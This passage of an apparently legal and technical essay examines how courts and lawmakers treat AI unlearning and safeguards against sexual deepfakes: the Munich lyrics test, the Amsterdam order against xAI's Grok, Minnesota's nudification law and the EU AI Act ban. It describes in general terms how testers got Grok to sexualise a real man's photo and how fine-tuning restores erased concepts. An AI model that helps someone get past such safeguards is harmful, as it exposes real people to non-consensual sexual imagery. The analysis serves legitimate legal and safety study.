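Under the Munich court's test, a model contains a long passage of a song if a simple question makes the model output it. The lyrics may still be in the model even if the question produces nothing, and the court would count a copy that only someone with the parameters could extract.

Removing lyrics is in some ways easier to check than removing a concept, because the words to remove are known, whereas nobody can list everything that makes up Ultraman. A model might also be able to draw a church using what it learned from other buildings, but it could hardly produce the exact words of a long song that way. A tester could fine-tune an unlearned model on the first half of each song and then ask for the second half. This training would make the model more likely to recite lyrics without giving it the missing words.

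The tester would still need a control, since some lines are easy to guess. Suppose a similar model has never seen the songs and receives the same fine-tuning. The tester can then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the missing words:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln p_{\text{unlearned}}(w_i) - \ln p_{\text{control}}(w_i)\right]$$

Here each probability is conditional on the preceding words. If unlearning has removed the lyrics, $\Delta$ should be close to zero. Suppose the unlearned model gives each word of a 25-word passage a probability of 0.3 and the control gives it 0.1. Then $\Delta$ is about 1.1, and the unlearned model is about 850 billion times as likely as the control to produce the passage, so it has clearly retained some of the song.

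But the model's chance of reciting the passage exactly is still less than one in ten trillion. The Munich court asked whether a model can recognisably reproduce the lyrics, so a trace this faint might not count as a copy. The legal standard may be less strict than the original definition of unlearning, which requires the model to match one retrained without the data. It may also be harder to apply, because an altered version can still be recognisable and a better extraction method might recover readable text from a faint trace.

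Failed attacks can't rule out that a better one would succeed, and Lee and colleagues showed with a bilingual model that a model can keep an ability even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. A mathematical guarantee would avoid this problem, but the low-compute unlearning methods now used on large models don't provide one. Training a new model on documented data would be stronger evidence, if the developer had also removed from that data the many copies and quotations of the songs found elsewhere on the web.

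A court doesn't need mathematical certainty, however. The German judges only had to be convinced that the lyrics were in the model, and a comparison of texts was enough. A provider might persuade a court that the lyrics were not in its model if independent testers with full access to the weights could not recover them. None of these four rulings decided what evidence of removal would be enough, because no provider presented a model from which it claimed to have removed the disputed work.

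## The Dutch court order against Grok

In March 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, assured a Dutch judge that its chatbot Grok did not let users make nude images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) found good reason to doubt this, and on 26 March ordered xAI to stop producing such images or pay a penalty for every day it failed. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls this the first binding order by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent. Unlike the Munich ruling on song lyrics, the order does not separately restrict what the model itself may hold, so xAI can comply by suppression alone, if suppression works.

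### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is a hosted service that people use through its own app, its website or the social network X. On X, every picture has a menu option to edit it with Grok, and users can then share the result directly on X.

Musk announced the editing feature around 29 December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that by 8 January Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images that users posted on X, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" covers more than nudity, so the estimate doesn't show how many people Grok undressed completely.

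xAI and X added restrictions in stages. On 4 January xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexual images of children, including filters that reject certain kinds of request. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced measures to stop the @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post these on X without any sign of moderation. By 20 January, according to xAI, it had tightened the limits on images of real people worldwide.

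Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, did not think this was enough. On 4 February it demanded that the companies stop, and when they did not reply it took them to court with the support of Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a fund for victims. It chose summary proceedings, in which a judge can order urgent measures without a full trial, based on what seems plausible. The defendants were xAI and two companies that run X: X Corp. in the United States and X Internet Unlimited Company in Ireland.

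### The test of 9 March

The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, well after the summons. They wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's image functions permitted either kind of image. At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits replied that its own tests had produced such images. The lawyers asked which account and tool Offlimits had used, and for the exact prompts, dates and results, so that xAI could investigate and close any gaps.

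That same day, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and received a video that put him in a sexualised context. The prompt contained some odd details, but it openly asked for him to undress and was not found by automated search, so the test was close to the mildest that researchers use on erased models. Offlimits said that Grok had not checked whether the man consented, and the companies did not dispute this.

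Offlimits also submitted pictures of a fictional girl who, it said, looked about 14. One was clearly sexualised but not explicitly nude, and the judge could not establish the girl's age with certainty. The judge did not decide whether the picture was illegal, finding it enough that users could evidently make pictures close to the legal limit and that the legality of such a picture would depend on its context.

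xAI responded that it had repeated the prompts and that the version of Grok built into X had refused them. The judge did not find this sufficient. A refusal is indeed weak evidence here, because image generators involve chance and Grok was available through other routes too. Offlimits had also sent its examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing, so xAI may have tried the prompts after it had a chance to block them.

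The companies admitted that they had not tested prompts giving an age under 18, because such tests are prohibited. The judge held that this admission did not fit the claim that such images were impossible. Researchers face the same prohibition, so some test harmless substitutes instead.

### Why the judge doubted the safeguards

xAI's defence contained a contradiction. It said that its safeguards made it impossible for Grok to produce sexual images of children, and also that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible. The judge added that the January measures seemed to cover the website and the version inside X, but apparently not the separate app.

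The two statements might be compatible if xAI meant only that it had blocked every method it knew of, but its lawyers had made the much stronger claim of impossibility. The single success in the video was enough to refute that claim, though we can infer little from it about how often the safeguards fail. The judge wrote that the denial and the video dated from the same day, while the judgment's own chronology puts the denial three days earlier, but this discrepancy hardly affects the reasoning.

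In deciding whether an order was necessary, the judge required the companies to show in sufficiently concrete terms that their measures worked. Offlimits had to show only that there was justified doubt about this, not that failures were common. The judge did not explain what evidence would settle the separate question of whether xAI has since breached the order.

### The legal bases, and the user's part

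For images of real people, the judge relied on the General Data Protection Regulation. A recognisable face is personal data, so a system that edits someone's photograph processes their personal data. The judge held that digitally undressing people without their consent breaches the regulation.

This doesn't work for a child who doesn't exist, so for sexual images of children the judge relied on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code. That article covers wrongful acts, including conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour in society. The judge held that helping users generate such images violates those standards.

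xAI objected that the user makes the picture and merely uses Grok as a tool. The judge answered that a court can order a company to prevent something whether or not the company is liable for it. Because xAI controls what Grok can do, it is the right party to prevent the images. The judge expressly left open whether xAI is also liable for them alongside its users.

The Amsterdam court's reasoning may apply to more cases than the Munich court's. The Munich judges accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output. The Amsterdam court based its decision on xAI's control over Grok, which xAI still has when a user writes a devious prompt.

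Other courts have yet to rule on liability. British MP Jess Asato's claim in the High Court in London concerns this question, according to *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July 2026, xAI sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to generate sexual abuse images of children. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind.

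### What the order forbids, and where

| Company | What it must not do |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generate or distribute sexual images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent |
| xAI | Produce, distribute, offer, display or possess, in the Netherlands, generated images that count as child pornography under Dutch law |
| X Corp. | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the first ban |
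| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either ban |

Each of the three companies owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it fails to comply, up to €10 million. Each must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how, or face the same penalty. The judge did not require an independent test. The order took effect immediately and applies even if the companies appeal.

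Reports disagree about how far the first ban reaches. Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) states that the judge refused a worldwide ban. Offlimits (2026) maintains that the ban applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. Metro is formally right, since Offlimits had asked for a ban that covered at least people living in the Netherlands, and the judge granted only that minimum. But the ban depends on where the person in the picture lives, not on where the user or the servers are. Moving servers to another country, a possible response to the Munich order, would therefore not exempt xAI from the Dutch ban for photographs of people living in the Netherlands.

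Offlimits also has a good practical point, because a photograph doesn't show where someone lives. xAI would have to find out where the person lives before each edit, or refuse every edit that undresses someone.

A similar difficulty is that the same picture can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the person shown consented to it, and no unlearning method can teach a model to distinguish the two. Erasing nudity from Grok's image model would also block images people had consented to. It might still not be enough to comply with the order, which also covers partial undressing.

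### Does a single image breach the order?

Lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of effort. A company breaches an obligation of result whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however hard it tried to prevent it, and an obligation of effort only if it took less care than the law requires. The judge used neither term, and parts of the ruling support each reading.

The wording of the bans favours reading them as an obligation of result. They forbid generating the images, without mentioning reasonable measures or an acceptable failure rate. The Guangzhou court, by contrast, required protection only against users' ordinary prompts. The Amsterdam judge also knew that xAI considered a 100% guarantee impossible, but made no exception on that ground.

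In the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the judge wrote that the companies will owe no penalties *if* they really make it impossible to generate and distribute the images, as they said they had. The English translation that Offlimits published has "as" instead of "if", which makes it look as though the judge accepted their claim. The judge therefore described only complete prevention as safe from penalties.

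But the first ban covers images made with "the functionality" that undresses people, and the judge described Offlimits' aim as ensuring that Grok no longer offers it. If xAI's service refused every normal request and a determined attacker got past its safeguards once, xAI could argue that it no longer offers the functionality. A later court might accept this, particularly if the attack needed unusual skill. The argument would be much weaker for the video of 9 March, which Grok made after an open request.

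A legal summary by Golunova (2026), *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, gives some support to both readings. It criticises the companies for not implementing "sufficient safeguards", which suggests that the order requires effort. It also says the ban on offering Grok through X lasts as long as anyone can still use Grok to make illegal images, which suggests that the order requires a result.

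On balance, the order is best read as an obligation of result, at least for requests an ordinary user might make. How strictly it applies to sophisticated attacks will remain uncertain until a court decides whether xAI owes a penalty when one succeeds.

### The case for a less strict standard

xAI's lawyers argued that some users will always get around safeguards. They also considered it unfair to fine the company for what third parties do, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026). The research on adversarial prompts supports the first point.

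A daily penalty makes even rare failures expensive. Suppose that people make $n$ attempts a day to undress Dutch residents, and that each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of succeeding. The chance that a day passes without a forbidden image is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If users made 1,000 attempts a day and safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, at least one forbidden image would still appear on about 63% of days. For a 95% chance of 100 days without one, xAI's safeguards could let through only about one attempt in 2 million. Tests with a few hundred prompts, like most of those on erased models, are far too small to show that a safeguard is this reliable.

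The penalty is also the same for one image as for 10,000 on the same day. If xAI can't reach zero, the penalty gives it little reason to cut the number from thousands to a handful, although each image avoided spares somebody harm. A standard based on effort, or a penalty for each image, would reward that reduction. In practice, xAI pays only for breaches that Offlimits can discover and prove, which makes the rule less strict but makes enforcement depend on luck and on how hard Offlimits looks.

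The strongest reply to xAI is that it does not have to let the public edit photographs of strangers. Even if a perfect filter is impossible, a company can withdraw a feature it can't make safe. Users would then lose many harmless edits, and the judge did not explicitly weigh that loss.

xAI also probably would not have done well under a standard of effort. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

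xAI wanted the test prompts to repair its service, as security teams do when outsiders report a flaw. Offlimits' director, Robbert Hoving, replied that the public are not guinea pigs and that a company should examine the risks before it releases a product, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*. He added that adjusting commands would not solve the problem, and the failed keyword filter in the Ultraman case supports him. Even so, xAI would find it hard to fix a weakness it could not reproduce.

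### After the ruling

Hoving was "100 percent" certain that xAI would appeal, and said he wanted to spend any penalties on further lawsuits. It is unclear whether the companies appealed, what they told Offlimits about compliance, or whether they have paid anything.

European regulators have been slower than the Dutch judge. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which could far exceed the Dutch penalties. Vergnolle, who was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Jahangir reports that Ireland's data protection authority and Ofcom, the British media regulator, have also opened investigations. In the United States, xAI has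 a separate case over Minnesota's law against nudification tools.

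## Minnesota's law against nudification tools

Minnesota's House File 1606 applies to anyone who offers a tool that can make sexual images of real people, and each violation can cost the provider up to $500,000. The Amsterdam court's order covered only particular companies and left some doubt about whether a single failure would breach it. The Minnesota law took effect on 1 August 2026, but a federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October while xAI challenges it.

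State lawmakers passed the bill by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). They had heard from three women whose photographs had been turned into pornography by a man they knew and trusted. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. The office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes her account.

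### What the law prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service.

An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable person. People count as identifiable if they can identify themselves, even if nobody else could.

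The definition of intimate parts comes from the state's law on sexual offences. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being". The definition isn't limited to women's breasts, and it doesn't mention whether clothing covers the part. A provider that erased only nudity from its model could therefore still break the law with a realistic edit that puts a clothed person in swimwear.

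The law doesn't mention consent, so providers don't have to establish it, as they do under the Dutch order. A program could check the uploaded picture and the result for body parts, and block the result if a new one appears. It would still have to determine whether the person is real, since the law doesn't cover invented people. It's less clear whether the law covers pictures made from a text prompt alone. The definition includes images that someone "generated" as well as altered, but it also refers to an original image, which a picture made from text may not have.

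Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, as well as punitive damages, legal costs and an order to stop. The attorney general can separately seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. These penalties go to a state account for victims of crime (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*). They can grow with each use, unlike the Amsterdam court's daily penalty.

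### No defence for reasonable safeguards

The text of Minnesota's law makes no exception for providers that didn't know what a user was doing, or even for those that took every reasonable precaution to prevent it. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, called this "basically strict liability" in MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). Strict liability means that someone is responsible for a result whether or not they were careless.

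xAI could argue that a company doesn't "allow" what it forbids and tries to block. That reading is possible, but it doesn't help with the separate ban on nudifying an image on a user's behalf, which is arguably what a hosted service does when it runs the model. When xAI complained of strict liability, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office didn't reply that good safeguards would protect it. Its lawyers answered that xAI knew how much illegal material Grok produced and could not disclaim responsibility for the natural consequences of its own technology. The duty is therefore best read as strict, though no court has yet ruled on this. Since $500,000 is a maximum, a judge could still order a careful provider to pay much less.

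The law exempts only services that require "technical skill" from the user, which means substantial individual skill and judgement in controlling the output. The state's lawyers give Photoshop as an example. But the exemption might also protect a provider whose safeguards only an expert can get past. If Grok refused every ordinary request and a researcher spent a week finding an adversarial prompt that worked, xAI could argue that its service required technical skill to nudify an image. That argument would be much weaker once the researcher published the prompt, because anyone could then copy it.

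The exemption also matters for open-weight models. The law covers downloads, so it seems to apply to a website that offers a model able to undress people. A bare model that users have to install and program themselves might be exempt, but the same model inside a simple app would not be. If the publisher had erased nudity from the model, a court might have to decide whether restoring it takes enough skill for the exemption to apply. It would be hard to argue that it does, because experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 restored erased concepts in a few minutes with standard tools.

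### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. The case went to Donovan Frank, a federal judge in Minnesota. As Frank (2026) explained in *Order*, he refused on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it faced no immediate harm.

Frank then considered whether to suspend the law until the lawsuit ended. On 18 August, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's case. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law but took no position on suspending the Minnesota law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

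On 4 September Frank again ruled against xAI. He found that xAI's delay strongly suggested a lack of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment couldn't undo. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, since xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing these images. He didn't decide whether the law violated the right to free speech. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

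xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. It disputed that it had been slow to sue and said that Grok had "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the court suspended the law during the appeal in a single sentence, without giving reasons, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports.

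This order is only weak evidence that the judges took xAI's arguments seriously. Courts normally consider who is likely to win before they suspend a law, but the judges may simply have thought that three months was a reasonable time to prepare a case. In February the same court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

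The suspension was apparently still in force in early December. In November, Oregon and Virginia each sued the company that runs Grok, alleging that it had deliberately weakened its rules against nudification. The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn* counts 16 earlier plaintiffs, including the city of Baltimore.

### Harmless images

xAI accepts that Minnesota may fight nonconsensual nude images, but objects that the law also covers harmless ones. It argues that the definition includes pictures without any nudity, and that the law has no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic images. According to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and another free-speech group also thought that some of the wording went too far.

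The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that the law protects people's choice about how much of their body to show. An AI image that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo overrides that choice, unlike a photo of a swimmer who posed in one. This account of the harm is reasonable, but it confirms that the law covers images without nudity. On consent, the state's lawyers say that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one with a camera.

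The state's lawyers are less convincing on satire. xAI cited a picture that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The lawyers replied that people could still make it in Photoshop, which implies that the law would stop them from making it with Grok. They also argued that the law exempts all parody, because nobody takes parody for fact. But the legal test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, and a photorealistic chest could meet that test even if the scene is obviously a joke.

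These examples may not be enough for xAI to win. Because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state's lawyers point out that xAI reported 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to a child-protection centre and 244 arrests in 2026, but gave no comparable figures for lawful images that the law would stop.

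### Regulating a tool or restricting speech

If the law restricts speech because of its content, the state must show a court that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Otherwise, the law only has to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

xAI argues that the stricter test applies, because whether an image is illegal depends on what it shows. The state's lawyers respond that the law regulates a tool. They compare it to the federal ban on software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs, which one appeals court likened to a ban on selling lock picks. They add that users create the images, so xAI has no speech of its own at stake.

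The comparison with lock picks fits an app that only undresses people, but it fits Grok less well because people also use Grok to make colouring pages and restore old family photographs. The state's lawyers answer that the law targets only one feature, which xAI has admitted it can selectively disable. But xAI can probably disable a type of edit or request rather than the ability to draw a naked body, which research on concept erasure shows isn't a separate part of an image model. Deciding which requests belong to that type takes a filter, and the filter will make mistakes.

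xAI also says that the state could rely on less restrictive laws, such as Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act, which deal with sharing images. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office calls these "downstream fixes rather than upstream solutions". A victim can use them only after somebody finds the image, and more than half of victims don't know who made it. The state's lawyers also argue that the injury happens when the image comes into existence, even if only the person who requested it ever sees it. Molly Kelley, another of the women who testified, made the same point to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. This is the state's best argument for a duty on providers, because they are the only ones who can act before the image exists. But it supports a duty to have good safeguards as well as it supports strict liability.

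### Fewer failures mean more blocked images

xAI's complaint about strict liability concerns a trade-off that every filter has. Suppose a filter gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden requests, but it also blocks more lawful ones that resemble them, such as an edit that puts an invented model in a swimsuit.

A simple model shows how steep the trade-off can be. Assume that the scores of forbidden requests and of similar lawful ones each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. If the provider lets through a share $m$ of forbidden requests, the share of similar lawful requests that it blocks is

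$$\Phi(z_m - d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and $z_m$ is the point that only a share $m$ of the curve exceeds. For $m$ = 1%, $z_m$ is 2.33. With $d = 3$ the filter blocks $\Phi(-0.67)$, or 25%, of similar lawful requests.

| Forbidden requests let through | Similar lawful requests blocked, $d = 3$ | Similar lawful requests blocked, $d = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 0.01% |
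| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but any filter that can't separate the two groups perfectly has the same problem. Changing the model's weights causes a similar problem, because erasing nudity tends to make the model worse at generating related concepts.

Strict liability affects which row of the table a provider chooses. Let $v$ be what the provider earns from a request, $p$ the chance that the result is illegal, $q$ the chance that the state discovers it, and $F$ the penalty. Accepting the request pays only if

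$$p < \frac{v}{qF}$$

If a provider earns 10 cents per request, and the state discovers every violation and always imposes the maximum penalty, the provider should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 5 million chance of being illegal. If the state discovers only one violation in 1,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 5,000, and the provider would still refuse a request that was 99.9% certain to be lawful. The image may be worth more to the user than the 10 cents the provider loses by refusing. If the law included a defence for reasonable safeguards, a provider that met the standard would owe nothing for the remaining failures and would have no reason to block so much.

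On the other hand, a provider with such a defence has little reason to do better than the standard requires. Strict liability gives it a reason to build a better filter, and the right-hand column shows how much lawful output that can save. The losses of lawful output also fall mainly on requests close to the forbidden ones, so colouring pages should be unaffected.

xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, as MPR News reports, and Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, writes that Grok had changed there before the September ruling. Even withdrawing a feature there may not protect xAI fully, because the law lets Minnesota courts hear a victim's case if either side lives in the state. A Minnesotan could therefore try to sue over an image that someone in Texas made.

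## The European Union's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent

Unlike Minnesota's law, the European Union's ban has an exception for providers that took every reasonable precaution. How the ban applies to general image generators depends mostly on this exception. A company can offer a model that is able to draw nudes if its safeguards are good enough, so whether concept erasure works is now a legal question as well as a technical one.

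The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation is best known for postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). It also adds two entries to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices: point (ba), on intimate images of real people, and point (bb), on child sexual abuse material. New paragraphs 1a and 1b limit the bans. Recital 12, in the regulation's preamble, explains how lawmakers meant them to work. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article.

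### Which images the ban covers

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The consent must be explicit and concern the particular image, so posing for a nude photograph doesn't count as agreeing to an AI version. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Paragraph 1b also exempts edits that don't expose more of the body, such as changing the background of an existing nude photograph.

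The EU definition is narrower than Minnesota's, which may cover swimwear, and the Dutch order's, which covers partial undressing. Seck and Maier (2026) noted in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that earlier drafts of the ban would have missed many of Grok's images, such as those of women in bikinis. The final text has the same gap. However, it gives providers a better-defined task, because the listed body parts are close to the targets of nudity detectors and concept erasure.

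Erasing nudity from a model would block more than the law requires, as it would under the Dutch order, including nudes of people who consented and of people who don't exist. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, so it doesn't restrict what a model may contain, unlike the Munich order on song lyrics.

Sources disagree about whether the ban reaches private users. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that private individuals now break the law if they use AI to make intimate images without consent. The law firm William Fry points out that the AI Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on users, so they fall mainly under national criminal law. William Fry's reading is better supported because it rests on a specific exclusion in Article 2. Where the ban on use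 applies, it covers only people who intend to make the forbidden material, not those who produce it by accident.

### Systems made for undressing people, and all the others

Under paragraph 1a, no provider may offer a system in the Union if its intended purpose is to make intimate images of people without their consent, even with safeguards. A company may still offer a tool for making such images with consent, but under recital 12 it should reliably collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox where the uploader confirms that the person agreed would hardly be enough. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, instead of the victim having to prove its absence. Seck and Maier warn that checking consent can threaten privacy,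 particularly for sex workers, because it may require people to identify themselves.

Most image generators, editors and chatbots have other purposes. The law bans such a system only if it meets two conditions in paragraph 1a. The material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions, "without requiring significant technical modification". The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that this is "not a strict prohibition".

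Concept erasure could help a provider with either part of this test. If it removed nudity from a model, nude images would no longer be a foreseeable outcome, and the provider might need no other safeguard. If it only suppresses nudity, the outcome may still be foreseeable, and a regulator would ask whether the erasure and the other safeguards are adequate together. The experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that most providers should expect erasure only to suppress nudity.

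### Foreseeable and reproducible

Nudification is easy to foresee with an editor that accepts photographs of people and follows free-form instructions, especially now that people have used Grok for it. Foreseeability is less clear for a model that makes pictures only from text, because it can't reproduce most victims' faces until somebody supplies them, for example by fine-tuning the model on a few photographs. Whether the outcome is foreseeable then depends on whether that fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification.

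The word "reproducible" seems to exclude an outcome that nobody can repeat. xAI's report that Grok had refused Offlimits' prompts on a second try mattered little in Amsterdam, but it might matter more under the regulation. But a prompt that works once in 20 attempts will work again for anyone who keeps trying, and the regulation doesn't state how often an outcome has to recur.

It is also unclear whether to judge foreseeability with a system's filters switched on. If filters counted, a well-filtered system would pass the foreseeability test, and the law's separate requirement of adequate safeguards would be largely redundant. It makes more sense to ask first what the system would produce without filters, and then whether the filters are adequate. Erasure is hard to place in this two-step test because it is both part of the system's training and a safeguard.

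### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 gives examples of measures a provider could take. The table shows how each might work for an image editor, and what would remain of the measure after someone downloaded the model.

| Measure | In an image editor | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Leave nude images out of the training data | Remains, though fine-tuning can teach the concept |
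| Refusal training | Train the system to decline requests to undress people | Remains until fine-tuning weakens it |
| Safe prompt design, output controls, prompt guardrails | Rewrite or block requests, and constrain the result | The user can leave them out |
| Content classification and filtering | Check uploads and results for intimate parts | The user can leave it out |
| Usage restrictions | Forbid nudification in the terms of use | Remain in the licence, but the publisher can't see breaches |
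| Abuse detection | Find accounts that keep trying | Doesn't work without the provider's servers |
| Notice and action | Respond to reports from victims and researchers | The publisher can change only the copies it controls |

The list doesn't mention machine unlearning or concept erasure. The closest measures on it are data cleaning and refusal training. Unlearning and erasure aren't ruled out, because the recital lists measures that safeguards "could include", but a provider can't cite the list as approval of them. Since usage restrictions are only one item among several, William Fry thinks a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

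Under recital 12, preventive measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, even when users misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

"State of the art" could mean what leading companies normally do or the best method researchers have published. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests to show someone nude or in a sexual act, and that users can get around these blocks. If the standard is common practice, such blocks may meet it. If it is the best published method, a provider that erased nudity with ESD in 2023 and has not updated its method since has fallen behind, because newer methods resist attacks far better. Under either meaning the measures must also work, so even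 a provider using the best available method could fail the test if that method doesn't reduce the likelihood of such images enough.

### "Reliably prevent" and "sufficiently reduce"

Paragraph 1a of the regulation requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but under recital 12 it is enough for them to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts might meet only the second standard on a popular service, where the remaining attempts could still produce many images.

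The strict reading relies on the rule that an article prevails over a recital. Hardly any image editor that accepts photographs of people could comply with the strict reading, because determined users can get around filters and concept erasure. The lenient reading also has support in the article, because paragraph 1a requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures. According to recital 14, the ban is a justified limit on free expression and business partly because it requires no more than that. Seck and Maier observe that no safeguard can fully prevent such images, and that the Parliament and the Council recognised this in their drafts.

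A court will probably choose something close to the lenient reading. The duty would then look more like an obligation of effort than one of result, in the terms used for the Dutch order. It would still depend partly on results, because a provider that had taken every measure on the list would break the law if its system kept producing the images.

The recital also requires this reduction "in each specific case", which might mean for each AI system or for each foreseeable kind of misuse. Under the second reading, a filter that blocked requests in English but not in Estonian would be inadequate, even if it performed excellently on average.

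Article 5 requires no approval or filing before launch, so Euronews (2026) overstated the rule when it reported that all providers had to prove by 2 December that their systems were safe. But the word "demonstrably" gives providers reason to keep evidence, which they will need if they are investigated. William Fry advises companies to have a written assessment of whether their system could foreseeably produce the material, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a process for acting on reports.

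### Correcting misuse

Paragraph 1a requires providers to have safeguards that prevent misuse and that correct it once someone observes or reports it, including ways around the provider's own filters. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, can log abuse, block prompts that get past its filter and retrain the filter. Recital 12 mentions that such providers could track and report methods of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

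The publisher of an open-weight model can't change or recall copies people have downloaded. The recital allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A publisher could release a corrected version, withdraw the old one from its own page, and ask hosting sites to take down add-ons that undress people in images.

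This allowance appears in the sentence about correction, and the requirement to prevent the material has no similar one. Preventive measures also have to be reasonable "for the specific AI system", though, and a publisher could argue that this has the same effect. The opposite argument is at least as good, because a company that knows it can't correct a model after release has more reason to make it safe beforehand.

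### "Significant technical modification"

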